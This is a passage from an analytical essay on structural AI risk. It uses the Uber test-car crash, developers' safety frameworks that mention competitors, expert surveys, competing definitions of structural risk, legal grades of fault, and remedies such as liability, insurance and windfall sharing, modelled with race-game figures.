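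Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished internal career pressures from external market pressures. The company's own incentives are a useful third category, because a company can gain from cutting safety even without a close rival.

| Incentive | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Career | Senior engineers earned over $400,000 a year and directors around $1 million, and they could lose these jobs if Khosrowshahi closed the unit. Some employees received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. | Fairly good, though it comes from unnamed employees. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had ended them. |
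| Company | The unit was spending at least $600 million a year and had to show progress. Using one operator per car allowed more testing with the same staff. | Strongest. Uber itself told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test cars. |
| Market | Uber was far behind competitors such as Google's Waymo. | Plausible as background, but no document ties it to a particular safety decision. |

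These incentives are connected, since Khosrowshahi might not have considered closing the unit if it had been ahead of Waymo. But managers of an expensive project with a sceptical boss have reason to exaggerate their progress even without competitors.

Other companies in the same market also made different choices. When the NTSB finished its report in 2019, all the developers testing in Pennsylvania were using two people per car. This shows that a competitive market can support the more cautious practice. It doesn't show what those developers would have done in 2017, because they may have learned from the crash, and the state's guidance called for either a second person or extra training at speeds above 25 mph.

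The way the industry measured progress is a better example of a structural cause. Companies commonly assumed that a car was smarter if it drove more miles without human help. Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives", because an operator might hesitate to take control if doing so made the results look worse. The NTSB describes a similar criticism of California's rule that companies report how often their software hands over control or an operator takes it. A company can improve that figure by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations. Such a measure can affect every company, including those with careful managers.

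The single-agent counterfactual is clear for the crash itself, because different decisions by Uber alone could have saved Herzberg's life. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. The counterfactual is less clear for the wider risk from test cars, since other developers could still test in Arizona in November 2019 in the same way Uber had.

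### Safety frameworks that mention competitors

No document shows Uber announcing that it would take fewer precautions if its rivals did, but some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have reserved the right to do something similar. They did so in their safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

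Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic's 2024 policy also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026, *Time* magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

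The argument for these clauses is reasonable. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model and the company's safeguards would stop 90 of them. If a rival then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and 80 of those 90 switch to it, the company's safeguards stop only ten people. They still cost as much to maintain and may drive away legitimate customers.

Under such a clause, one careless company can lower the standard for the others. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer would limit the decline, because the least careful company could not use the same clause. But if every company followed this rule, safeguards could still fall to just above the least careful developer's level.

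Zwetsloot and Dafoe had pointed to similar reasoning in military policy. They quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an operational advantage from the weapons' speed.

These clauses are better evidence of competitive reasoning than anything in the Uber case, because the companies name their rivals' behaviour as a reason to change their own. But a clause shows only what a company wants to be free to do, not that it has lowered its safeguards or would have kept them higher without competition.

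### Shorter tests and late safety reports

Reports of shortened testing come closer to showing that a developer cut safety work. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate some of its latest models, compared with several months previously. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

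Both explanations could be true. A company that automates its tests can do the same work in less time, so the number of days spent testing does not alone measure safety. But some dangers show up only after people have used a model for weeks, and automation may not find those any sooner.

Companies have also published safety information late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing this first release as experimental. Several weeks later, it published a model card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

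A late report is weaker evidence than a short test, because the company may have finished the tests on time and been slow to write them up. Still, outsiders cannot check the company's judgement until they have the report, and by then many people may be using the model.

### Anthropic's delay

Companies sometimes slow down despite competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

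The announcement is evidence against the idea that competition leaves a company no choice. The strength of that evidence depends on how much the company lost by delaying. In the race models, a developer with a comfortable lead can be more cautious, so a delay by a company that was behind would be more surprising.

The AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of its length. This appears to support the structural argument's third premise, that changing one actor's behaviour leaves the risk almost unchanged.

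But the estimate concerns when dangerous capabilities arrive, and risk also depends on how well prepared people are. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to secure its next model against theft, it could reduce the danger without changing that date. Competitors may not be the only reason the figure is small, since Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research during the delay. The effect would be larger if other companies slowed down in response.

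### How experts judge the pressure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes competition as an obstacle to managing risk. It warns that developers may invest less in testing and safeguards so that they can release models quickly. This is a judgement about incentives and does not show how much less developers actually invest.

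In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify expert opinion with a Delphi study. In this kind of study, participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. 214 experts completed all three.

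The experts considered 24 risks but rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming no additional measures against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones.

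Competitive dynamics received an average severity score of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest in the study. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the five most severe risks.

| Risk | No additional measures | Pragmatic measures | Proportional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
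| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |

The experts seem to have thought competition was dangerous but comparatively easy to reduce, which is surprising if the difficulty is getting rivals to act together. Saeri and colleagues suggest that higher probabilities may have fallen further because they had more room to fall, but that cannot explain why the probability for competitive dynamics fell by about as many points as the one for dangerous capabilities, despite starting lower. The experts had no list of measures to consider, so some may have imagined an effective agreement among developers, which would already have solved much of the problem.

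The figures are averages of the experts' personal beliefs. The 95% confidence interval for the 16.6% figure, 12.0% to 21.6%, reflects only variation among the experts, not the chance that they are all wrong. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part, and earlier research found that subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

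More fundamentally, the study could not test whether competition makes developers less safe. The definition the experts received already described a race that increases the risk of releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems". When Saeri and colleagues discuss why a company might hesitate to slow down, they cite Armstrong and colleagues' race model and Askell and colleagues' work on cooperation. So the study shows that many experts take the argument seriously, but it adds little independent evidence that it is correct.

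Large companies rarely mention the problem in public. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined annual reports and other documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. None of the top 100 acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk, although 41% acknowledged discrimination by AI. Several leading AI developers are missing from the sample because they were not listed. A company may also recognise the risk but not want to tell its investors that it is cutting corners to keep up.

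### Telling competition apart from carelessness and optimism

A company can release an unsafe product because it fears its rivals, because nobody checked the danger properly, or because its managers checked and wrongly concluded the danger was small. The company's records and its response to changes should differ in each case, even though the product may look the same.

| Explanation | What internal records would show | What would change the decision |
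|---|---|---|
| Competition | Managers wanted more precautions but worried that a rival would get ahead. | Confidence that rivals will take the same precautions |
| Carelessness | Nobody had assessed the danger, or nobody was responsible for doing so. | Clear responsibilities and routine checks |
| Optimism | Managers had assessed the danger and thought it acceptable. | Evidence that the danger is greater |

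Most of the evidence about Uber, including its missing safety plan and unwatched videos, fits carelessness. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, turned Volvo's braking back on and limited its cars to 25 mph, even though Business Insider reported that Waymo and GM had never halted their road tests. If fear of falling behind had been the main obstacle to these precautions, months without road testing should have increased that fear. But the crash had also changed Uber's incentives, because Arizona's governor had suspended its testing there and a second death might have ended the project.

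The most useful records from AI developers would be dated plans that state how long each test should take, why anyone shortened it and what the testers had found by then. Researchers could then compare models released soon after a rival's launch with models released in quieter periods. Suppose average testing time fell from ten weeks to four for models facing a new rival, and from ten to seven for the others. Automation and other general changes might explain three of the six weeks lost in the first group, and competition might explain up to three.

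Even that comparison could mislead if companies rush their simpler models to answer a rival and save the riskier ones for later. Researchers would have to compare models with similar capabilities and check whether the shorter tests missed dangers that longer ones would have found. They could also look at how companies respond to a common rule. If a regulator required every developer to test for ten weeks, companies that had cut their tests only because of competition should have little reason to object, while optimists would still consider the extra weeks a waste of time.

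## Whether structural risk is a separate category

An accident may also have structural causes. For example, a company can shorten its tests because of competition as well as carelessness and optimism. Writers disagree about what "structural risk" means. Some use the term for a way of examining any risk from AI, while others use it for a third category beside accidents and misuse.

The 2019 article gives some support to both readings. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structure a "perspective" and applied it to the Uber crash, which they agreed looked like an accident. But they introduced it by arguing that AI's effects on nuclear deterrence and cyber operations did not fit neatly into the existing categories of accident and misuse, and their conclusion referred to "structural risks". *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on the European Union's AI law, goes further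 by listing accident, misuse and structural risks, and cites their article for the third.

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* partly because they had found the boundaries of such a class confusing. They insist that structure is first of all a perspective, which anyone can take on any risk by asking how incentives make harmful actions more likely. They still find it useful to pick out two groups of cases:

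- AI risks with structural causes, such as pressure on researchers to publish methods that other people can misuse
- risks from outside AI that AI makes worse, such as a nuclear war that becomes more likely because AI exposes hidden missiles

Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse, but each also includes cases that involve neither malice nor incompetence. Clarke later thought that even this grouping was needlessly abstract. He suggested simply remembering that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture of all three.

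### What share of AI risk is structural?

The structural perspective doesn't sort possible disasters into separate groups, because the same disaster can have misuse, accident and structural causes. An analyst therefore can't use it to calculate what share of the total risk is structural, since that would require putting each disaster into exactly one group.

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, mostly because competition leads it to rush its tests and the rushed tests miss engineering faults. Without competition, or with faultless engineering, the risk would be 2%. Each cause therefore accounts for eight percentage points, which adds up to 16 when the total risk is only ten. Both figures are correct, but they can't be treated as shares of the total because they overlap. The same problem arose in Gan's model of three AI companies, where competition's contribution to the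 risk depended on which cause Gan removed first.

An analyst could define a category of structural disasters by a rule, such as counting a disaster as structural if incentives were its most important cause. Clarke and Whittlestone accept that people may do this but warn that the category would have vague boundaries. In the example above, the two causes matter equally, so the rule doesn't determine whether the disaster is structural.

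Some claims about structural risk require structural risks to be a separate class. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) is structural, "like climate change". He recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer, although on their reading it makes no sense to ask what proportion of risk is structural. Krueger's claim is easier to defend if it means that incentives contribute to most of the danger, which could be true even if technical failures also contribute to most of it. *What we're missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly treats structural risks as a neglected group with possibly catastrophic consequences.

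People can set priorities without knowing what share of the risk comes from each cause. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. Suppose better engineering and an agreement between competitors would each, on its own, lower a risk from 10% to 2%. If the engineering costs less, a company should start with it. The agreement could then lower the risk by at most two more percentage points, so its value depends on which measures are already in place.

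### Google DeepMind's criterion

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, turned the single-agent counterfactual into a criterion. Their paper sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole, and Dafoe is one of its authors. It covers four areas:

| Area | Source of the harm |
|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately makes an AI system cause harm, against the developer's wishes. |
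| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. |
| Mistakes | An AI system causes harm without knowing that it will. |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing one person's behaviour, or the alignment or safety controls of one system, would not have been enough to prevent the harm. |

Shah and colleagues grouped risks by the kind of remedy that would work. They say this is not a categorisation, because the groups overlap and leave gaps. A developer can reduce misuse by restricting access to a model, and misalignment by training and monitoring it differently. Each structural risk often needs its own solution, and many of these solutions require norms or institutions that a developer can't create alone. Shah and colleagues therefore left structural risks out of their technical strategy. They added that better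 alignment techniques would still help governments, which could then require models to meet even loosely worded standards.

This division is sensible for a technical paper, but a reader could take it to mean that incentives matter only in the fourth area. Competition can also lead a developer to weaken the access controls that prevent misuse. Shah and colleagues recognise this elsewhere in the paper, where they call for shared standards so that competitors do not undercut each other on safety. They also consider severe harm from mistakes more plausible in military settings, where rivalry may push states to deploy AI despite the risks.

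A later section of the same paper instead describes structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes develop slowly enough to give people time to respond. One of its examples is an AI companion that distracts someone from real relationships. A company could often prevent that harm by changing one product, so the example would not meet the single-agent criterion.

Neither definition fits the nuclear example well, because one government's restraint might prevent a war, and a leader who orders a first strike intends to destroy the rival's weapons. Both definitions may therefore exclude Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example, so they depart somewhat from the original argument.

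### Two other ways of sorting the risks

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks into three groups:

- Existing social conditions make AI more dangerous. For example, a tradition of sharing software openly may lead developers to release models whose safeguards anyone can remove.
- AI changes social conditions. For example, algorithms that select content for social media may make politics more extreme.
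- The two kinds of change reinforce each other. In Kilian's account, distrust between the United States and China led to American restrictions on advanced chips, which sped up China's own chip-making and created a black market.

The first two groups correspond closely to the two questions in the 2019 article. Kilian added feedback loops because he thinks they can be the main cause of a catastrophe. He admits that the division leaves it unclear which kind of change comes first, since each leads to more of the other.

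Kilian calls structural risks a distinct category, but he also writes that most AI risks have structural underpinnings and that structure is clearer as a perspective. His groups of structural risks are broad enough to include someone using AI to design a biological weapon, which is a standard case of misuse. He also looks beyond incentives to trust and power. This breadth may help a government decide what to watch, but it mixes the harms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument explains with harms it doesn't explain.

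In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 descriptions of risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorted them both by cause and by type of hazard or harm. They classified causes by whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. This scheme has no category for incentives, so if a company released an unsafe product to beat a rival, the cause would probably be classified as human, which is accurate but omits why the company did it.

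The other scheme, which has seven domains and 24 subdomains, does include incentives, but it splits the harms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe grouped together across several domains. "Competitive dynamics" is a subdomain of socioeconomic and environmental harm. "Multi-agent risks", which include conflict or collusion caused by incentives, fall under AI safety and failures. Monopolies fit best under the centralisation of power, and loss of privacy has its own domain.

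This arrangement helps people find gaps in their plans. For example, only 7% of the frameworks covered multi-agent risks. But nobody could use it to estimate what share of AI risk is structural, because Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk was. If 5% of the descriptions concerned competition, competition might cause half of the danger or almost none of it.

### Four hard cases

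A good criterion for structural risk should identify the cases in which incentives explain the harm. DeepMind's single-agent criterion correctly classifies only one of the four cases below.

| Case | Does it meet the criterion? | Do incentives explain the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Many potential terrorists | Yes, if several AI models could help them | They may explain why developers released the models, but not why people attack. |
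| A monopolist | No | Largely |
| The Uber engineers | No | Partly |
| Gradual loss of privacy | Yes | Largely |

Suppose AI would enable each of 200 people to carry out a terrorist attack, and each has an independent 1% chance of trying and succeeding. The chance of at least one attack is 87%. Arresting one of the 200 lowers it by less than 0.2 percentage points, or not at all if a terrorist group recruits a replacement. So changing one person's behaviour barely reduces the risk, even though these attacks are plainly misuse.

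Even with the same attackers and motives, the number of AI models also affects whether the case is structural. If all 200 people depend on one model, safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten would reduce the chance of an attack to 18%. The case would not be structural, because one system's safety controls would prevent most of the harm. If the attackers can switch between five equally useful models, the case becomes structural, because safeguards on only one model would not reduce the chance of an attack.

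A defender of the criterion could point out that 200 separate attackers do not interact with each other. That would exclude the attackers, but not the group that replaces its members or the five developers whose releases undermine each other's safeguards.

The criterion can be too narrow. Suppose AI gives large companies such an advantage that only one survives, and it then doubles its prices. The company could end the harm with a single decision, so the case fails the criterion. Yet Zwetsloot and Dafoe named monopolistic markets as a structural harm. The company's incentives also explain its prices very well, since a new chief executive would probably charge just as much.

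This suggests a different test, which is whether another competent and well-meaning person in the same position would probably have done the same. The monopolist passes this test, but a company owner who raised prices out of spite would not. The answer is less clear for the Uber engineers. Uber could have prevented the crash on its own, so the case fails DeepMind's criterion. Career pressure may have led other engineers to make the same choices, but some of Uber's competitors later used two people in each test car, so the pressure did not determine everything. The replacement test also has a weakness, because it requires guessing how an ordinary person would behave.

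Loss of privacy fits the criterion best. If 50 companies hold a person's address and shopping habits, one company deleting its copy barely changes what strangers can find out. Each company has a reason to keep collecting while the others do. But a single government can also use AI to watch all its citizens, and it could decide on its own to stop. "AI-aided loss of privacy" is therefore too broad to classify without specifying who collects the data and why.

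Shah and colleagues also do not specify how much one actor's restraint must reduce a risk to count as preventing the harm. In Gan's model, restraint by one company lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, which could be classified either way without a threshold. The single-agent counterfactual works better as a measure of how much risk one actor's restraint would remove than as a boundary between categories.

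### Who gets the blame

Krueger objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse mainly on moral grounds. In his view, calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who developed and deployed the technology, though they should have known better and some almost certainly did. He thought "misuse" was no better as a label, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Most people, he argued, are just somewhat selfish and will accept some danger to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

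Krueger made the same complaint when Clarke and Whittlestone wrote that the Uber crash could be well described as an accident risk. He found it hard to believe the engineers had not realised that disabling an emergency brake would probably make the car less safe. Clarke largely agreed, and said he would now call the crash only partly an accident.

Rohin Shah, lead author of the later DeepMind paper, replied to Krueger that people do assign blame for accidents. They call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners accidents and still hold Boeing responsible. Shah thought the word "structural" sounded like an excuse instead, because it suggested that the problem lay in the structure and that no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but he worried that if people spoke only of accidents, they would conclude that developers just needed to be more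 careful, and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

Ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter. Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, wrote that road safety specialists are giving up the word "accident", which he thinks suggests that nobody should be blamed. Steven Byrnes replied that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station, assigned plenty of blame.

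Writers on AI also define "accident" differently. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* counts carelessness among the causes of accidents, so its definition leaves room for blame. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as failures that happen even though developers mean well and follow reasonable safety practices. One of its examples is the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. But Shah and colleagues cite Challenger as a case in which senior managers did not take concerns from lower levels seriously enough. If they are right, the example does not fit the definition, and it supports Krueger's fear that the word can hide negligence.

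There is also evidence for Shah's fear. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI organisations may drift towards failure "not through negligence or malice" but through organisational dynamics, even if they complete every safety process. That may explain well how the drift starts, but managers who have read such a warning and do nothing could well be negligent.

The DeepMind paper sums up structural risks as harms for which no single agent is at fault. This does not follow from its criterion, which is whether one agent could have prevented the harm. Fault also depends on what the agent knew and chose to do. If two people each independently put a fatal dose of poison in someone's drink, neither could have saved the victim by holding back, but both are guilty of trying to kill.

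### Legal grades of fault

Krueger suggested replacing "accident" and "misuse" with the grades lawyers use for a person's state of mind, which he adapted from Hal Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021). The examples in the table are invented.

| Grade | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person aims to cause the harm. | A developer builds a system to disable a rival's network. |
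| Oblique intent | The person has another aim but knows that the harm is virtually certain to follow. | A company sells its users' secrets for profit, knowing that they will lose their privacy. |
| Recklessness | The person knowingly takes an unreasonable risk. | A company knows that its model could help attackers, but releases it without safeguards to beat a rival. |
| Negligence | The person should have seen the risk but did not. | Nobody at the company checks whether the model could help attackers. |
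| Accident | Nobody could have expected the person to see the risk. | The model has a fault that thorough tests could not have found. |

The details vary between countries. The US Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, has four levels of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence (Ashton, 2021, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*). Some laws also impose strict liability, which requires proof of the harm but not of the person's state of mind.

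The standard example of oblique intent is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance money. He does not want the passengers to die, but he knows that they almost certainly will if the bomb explodes. In England, that knowledge can be enough to convict him of murder.

Developers in a race will rarely meet that standard, because even a very dangerous project may not be virtually certain to cause a disaster. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with maximum enmity and a lead of 0.3 accepts a 70% risk. If that risk is unreasonable, the leader is reckless. Recklessness also best describes Krueger's case, since people who trade some danger for a personal benefit know about the danger but don't think harm is certain.

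These grades distinguish cases that "accident" groups together. But Rob Bensinger, replying to a similar proposal under Krueger's post, pointed out that a researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" may not feel reckless and may decide the warning is for someone else. One disaster can also involve several grades, for example a negligent engineer, a reckless manager and an attacker who intends the harm. Because the grades classify people's conduct, they are no better than a perspective at dividing AI risk into shares. They also don't show why many companies would become reckless at the same time, which structural explanations are meant to explain.

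### Do incentives excuse people who respond to them?

Krueger allowed that the Uber engineers may have felt they had no choice because their livelihoods were at risk. Fear of losing a job can reduce the blame for taking a small risk, but it is a poor excuse for knowingly endangering strangers. The excuse is also weaker for people with more power. An executive who pays bonuses for speed has helped create the pressure on the engineers, so a structural explanation can increase the number of people who share the blame.

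Another excuse is that refusing would have changed nothing, because someone else would have caused the harm. The two poisoners could both make this argument, but it does not clear either of them. It may still be a good reason for a government to change the incentives instead of punishing one person.

A better defence is that taking part makes the outcome less bad. Ashton discusses a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will seriously injure the child but the fire would kill them. A company might similarly argue that it has to race because a less careful rival would otherwise win.

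Suppose the company's system would carry a 20% risk of disaster and its rival's would carry a 30% risk. If the company withdraws, the rival wins and the risk is 30%. If it stays and each is equally likely to win, the average risk is 25%, so staying lowers the risk, as the defence claims. But if the competition leads the rival to accept a 45% risk, the average rises to 32.5%, and staying makes things worse. The defence depends on how the rival responds, and a company that profits from the race has a reason to be optimistic about that response.

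Excusing actors because of their incentives can also change those incentives. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes how incentives lead organisations to work on making products do more and to neglect safety, which weakens accountability. Saeri and colleagues report that experts in their Delphi study tended to hold responsible the actors who face competitive pressure against precaution. If that pressure fully excused these actors, they would lose one of their few selfish reasons to be careful, which is that a reckless decision can lead to dismissal, a damaged reputation or court-ordered damages.

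## Changing incentives within a country through law, liability and shared gains

Zwetsloot and Dafoe ended their 2019 article by calling for a wider range of experts to work on AI policy and for more thought about norms and institutions that could change the behaviour of many actors at once.

People worried about misuse were already learning from specialists in biotechnology, another dual-use field, and people worried about accidents looked to engineers and machine learning researchers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought social scientists and historians should join them, because many of them study how war, segregation or climate change can come about without anyone wanting it. But few social scientists outside economics had paid much attention to AI, and those who began studying it would need engineers to explain what the systems could do.

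Zwetsloot and Dafoe made their second recommendation in response to the many "AI for good" projects that concentrated on one company or one country. That approach works for a problem such as accidental bias in an algorithm, which a company can correct by itself, but not for a race, where a company that slows down may lose. They wanted the work on institutions to start while things were calm, so that governments could settle how to negotiate before a crisis began.

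Zwetsloot and Dafoe expected incentives to be easier to change within a country than between countries. A country has a legislature, agencies and courts that can write rules and decide who pays for harm. Companies know these rules and accept them, even if grudgingly. States have no such authority above them. Within a country, they thought the biggest obstacle is usually that regulators lack resources and competence.

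### Minimum standards for every competitor

A legal minimum for safety lowers the payoff of cutting safety. In the prisoner's dilemma between two AI companies, a company that cut safety gained 2 if its rival was careful (5 instead of 3) and 1 if its rival was careless (1 instead of 0). A penalty of more than 2 for cutting safety would make the careful choice better in both cases, so neither company would have to trust the other.

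The penalty applies only if the regulator detects the violation. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 4, and if it catches one in ten, more than 20. A regulator could in principle make up for poor detection with heavier fines, but it can't collect more than the company owns.

A legal minimum for safety can lead a team to take more precautions than the law requires. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity chose a safety level of only 0.3, because the follower could otherwise have won by taking no precautions. If the law requires both teams to keep a safety level of at least 0.6, the leader can choose a level just under 0.9 and still win, and the risk of disaster falls from 70% to about 10%.

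Real regulators can't measure a company's safety on a scale from 0 to 1, so they have to set requirements they can check, such as the length of a test or the share of computing power used for safety research. A company may meet these requirements without making its system much safer. The requirements can also become outdated from one model to the next.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, so carelessness becomes less profitable. It also gives the developer a reason to find out which precautions are best, so the government doesn't need to know in advance.

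*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines why liability may fail. A company may be "judgment-proof", meaning it has too little money to pay for the damage. It may expect a government bailout, or its founders may be too optimistic about their product.

Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of damage, and a precaution that costs $100 million would cut its probability from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution prevents $500 million of damage on average, so it is worth the money. But a company with $10 billion in assets can lose no more than that. The precaution saves the company only $50 million on average, so the company has no financial reason to pay for it.

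Insurance could correct this. An insurer covering the full $100 billion would have to charge at least $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it, so the precaution would pay for itself. But the company would not buy such a policy voluntarily, because its own expected loss without insurance is only $100 million, which is one reason to make insurance compulsory.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that customers have less incentive to be careful when someone else bears their losses. Insurers can counter this by charging riskier customers more, making customers pay part of any loss, monitoring them or refusing to cover them. Trout asks when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. In other industries, some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to hide information.

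Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, because market forces give the company less reason to prevent them. He proposes a narrow mandate that would require a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. The mandate would encourage them to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. They could not rely on a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures. Each developer in a mutual would help pay for its rivals' disasters, so it would have a financial reason to want them to be careful. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research.

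Insurers struggle to price a new kind of catastrophe because they have no record of past losses. If one insurer puts the probability at 1% and another at 0.1%, their premiums could differ tenfold, and developers would prefer the cheaper policy. Insurance also cannot compensate anyone for a disaster that destroys the insurer and the courts.

People may also respond less to private risk than the theory assumes. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players responded less than predicted when the researchers raised an already high risk. The experiment is only weak evidence against liability, because a company with lawyers and an insurer may calculate more carefully than a person playing an online game.

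### Sharing the winner's gains

A government or a group of companies can also reduce the reward for coming first. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit in advance to donating a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes.

Bova and colleagues added the clause to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner donates. Let *d* measure how bad a company considers the donations compared with a disaster, from 0 (as good as winning the money itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The companies then behave as if their enmity were:

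*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*)

The table applies this to a race with a lead of 0.3, an enmity of 1 and a *d* of 0.4.

| Share donated | Effective enmity | Risk of disaster | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 70% | 0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 52% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.29 | 0% | 0.68 | 0.48 |

The leader is better off giving away 80% of the prize, because it is then sure of avoiding a disaster and also places some value on the donations. The follower gains too, since it cares about the causes its rival supports. The choice of causes matters, because if both companies considered the donations as bad as a disaster, *d* would be 1 and the clause would have no effect on safety.

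Each company might prefer to stay out and let the others make the race safer. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs. They find that companies have most to gain from joining when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. A harder problem is making the promise credible, because a company that wins an enormous prize might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

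Other evidence suggests that a smaller prize would slow the race. In Gan's model of three AI companies, if the winner's prize is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, racing companies cut their capability research from 50% to 8% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier experiments in which people often took more risks when a contest was closer to winner-take-all.

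But a Windfall Clause can share only what the winner is able to give away. Bova and colleagues allow the prize to include market share or economic power, but they assume that a company can divide it like money. A founder who wants to decide how advanced AI behaves would still want to win, even after promising to donate all the money.

Gan considers a more radical form of sharing, in which every company immediately publishes its discoveries about AI capabilities. No company could then get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace set by a common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use what they published. Gan's model covers only catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI, so it also omits the risk of people misusing the published methods.

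### Making safety cheaper

Some safety research reduces how much speed or profit a developer gives up by being careful. Nobody has to force developers to use it, and they don't have to agree with each other first. Race models differ on how much of the benefit would last once competitors respond.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, halving the speed that teams lose for each unit of safety has the same effect as doubling the maximum capability µ. For two teams with maximum enmity and public capabilities, raising µ from 1 to 2 cuts the average risk from 67% to 42%. Gan's results are less encouraging. The table shows what happens if each month of safety research produces more knowledge.

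| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies kept the same speed | Risk after they speed up | Share of the benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as high | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times as high | 51% | 59% | About a third |
| Twice as high | 32% | 44% | 29% |

The risk in Gan's model starts at 75%, so better safety research still helps considerably, but in the model by Stafford and colleagues, a modest improvement could increase the overall danger. The results differ partly because companies in Gan's model can respond only by changing their speed, while states in the other model can decide to deploy a riskier version.

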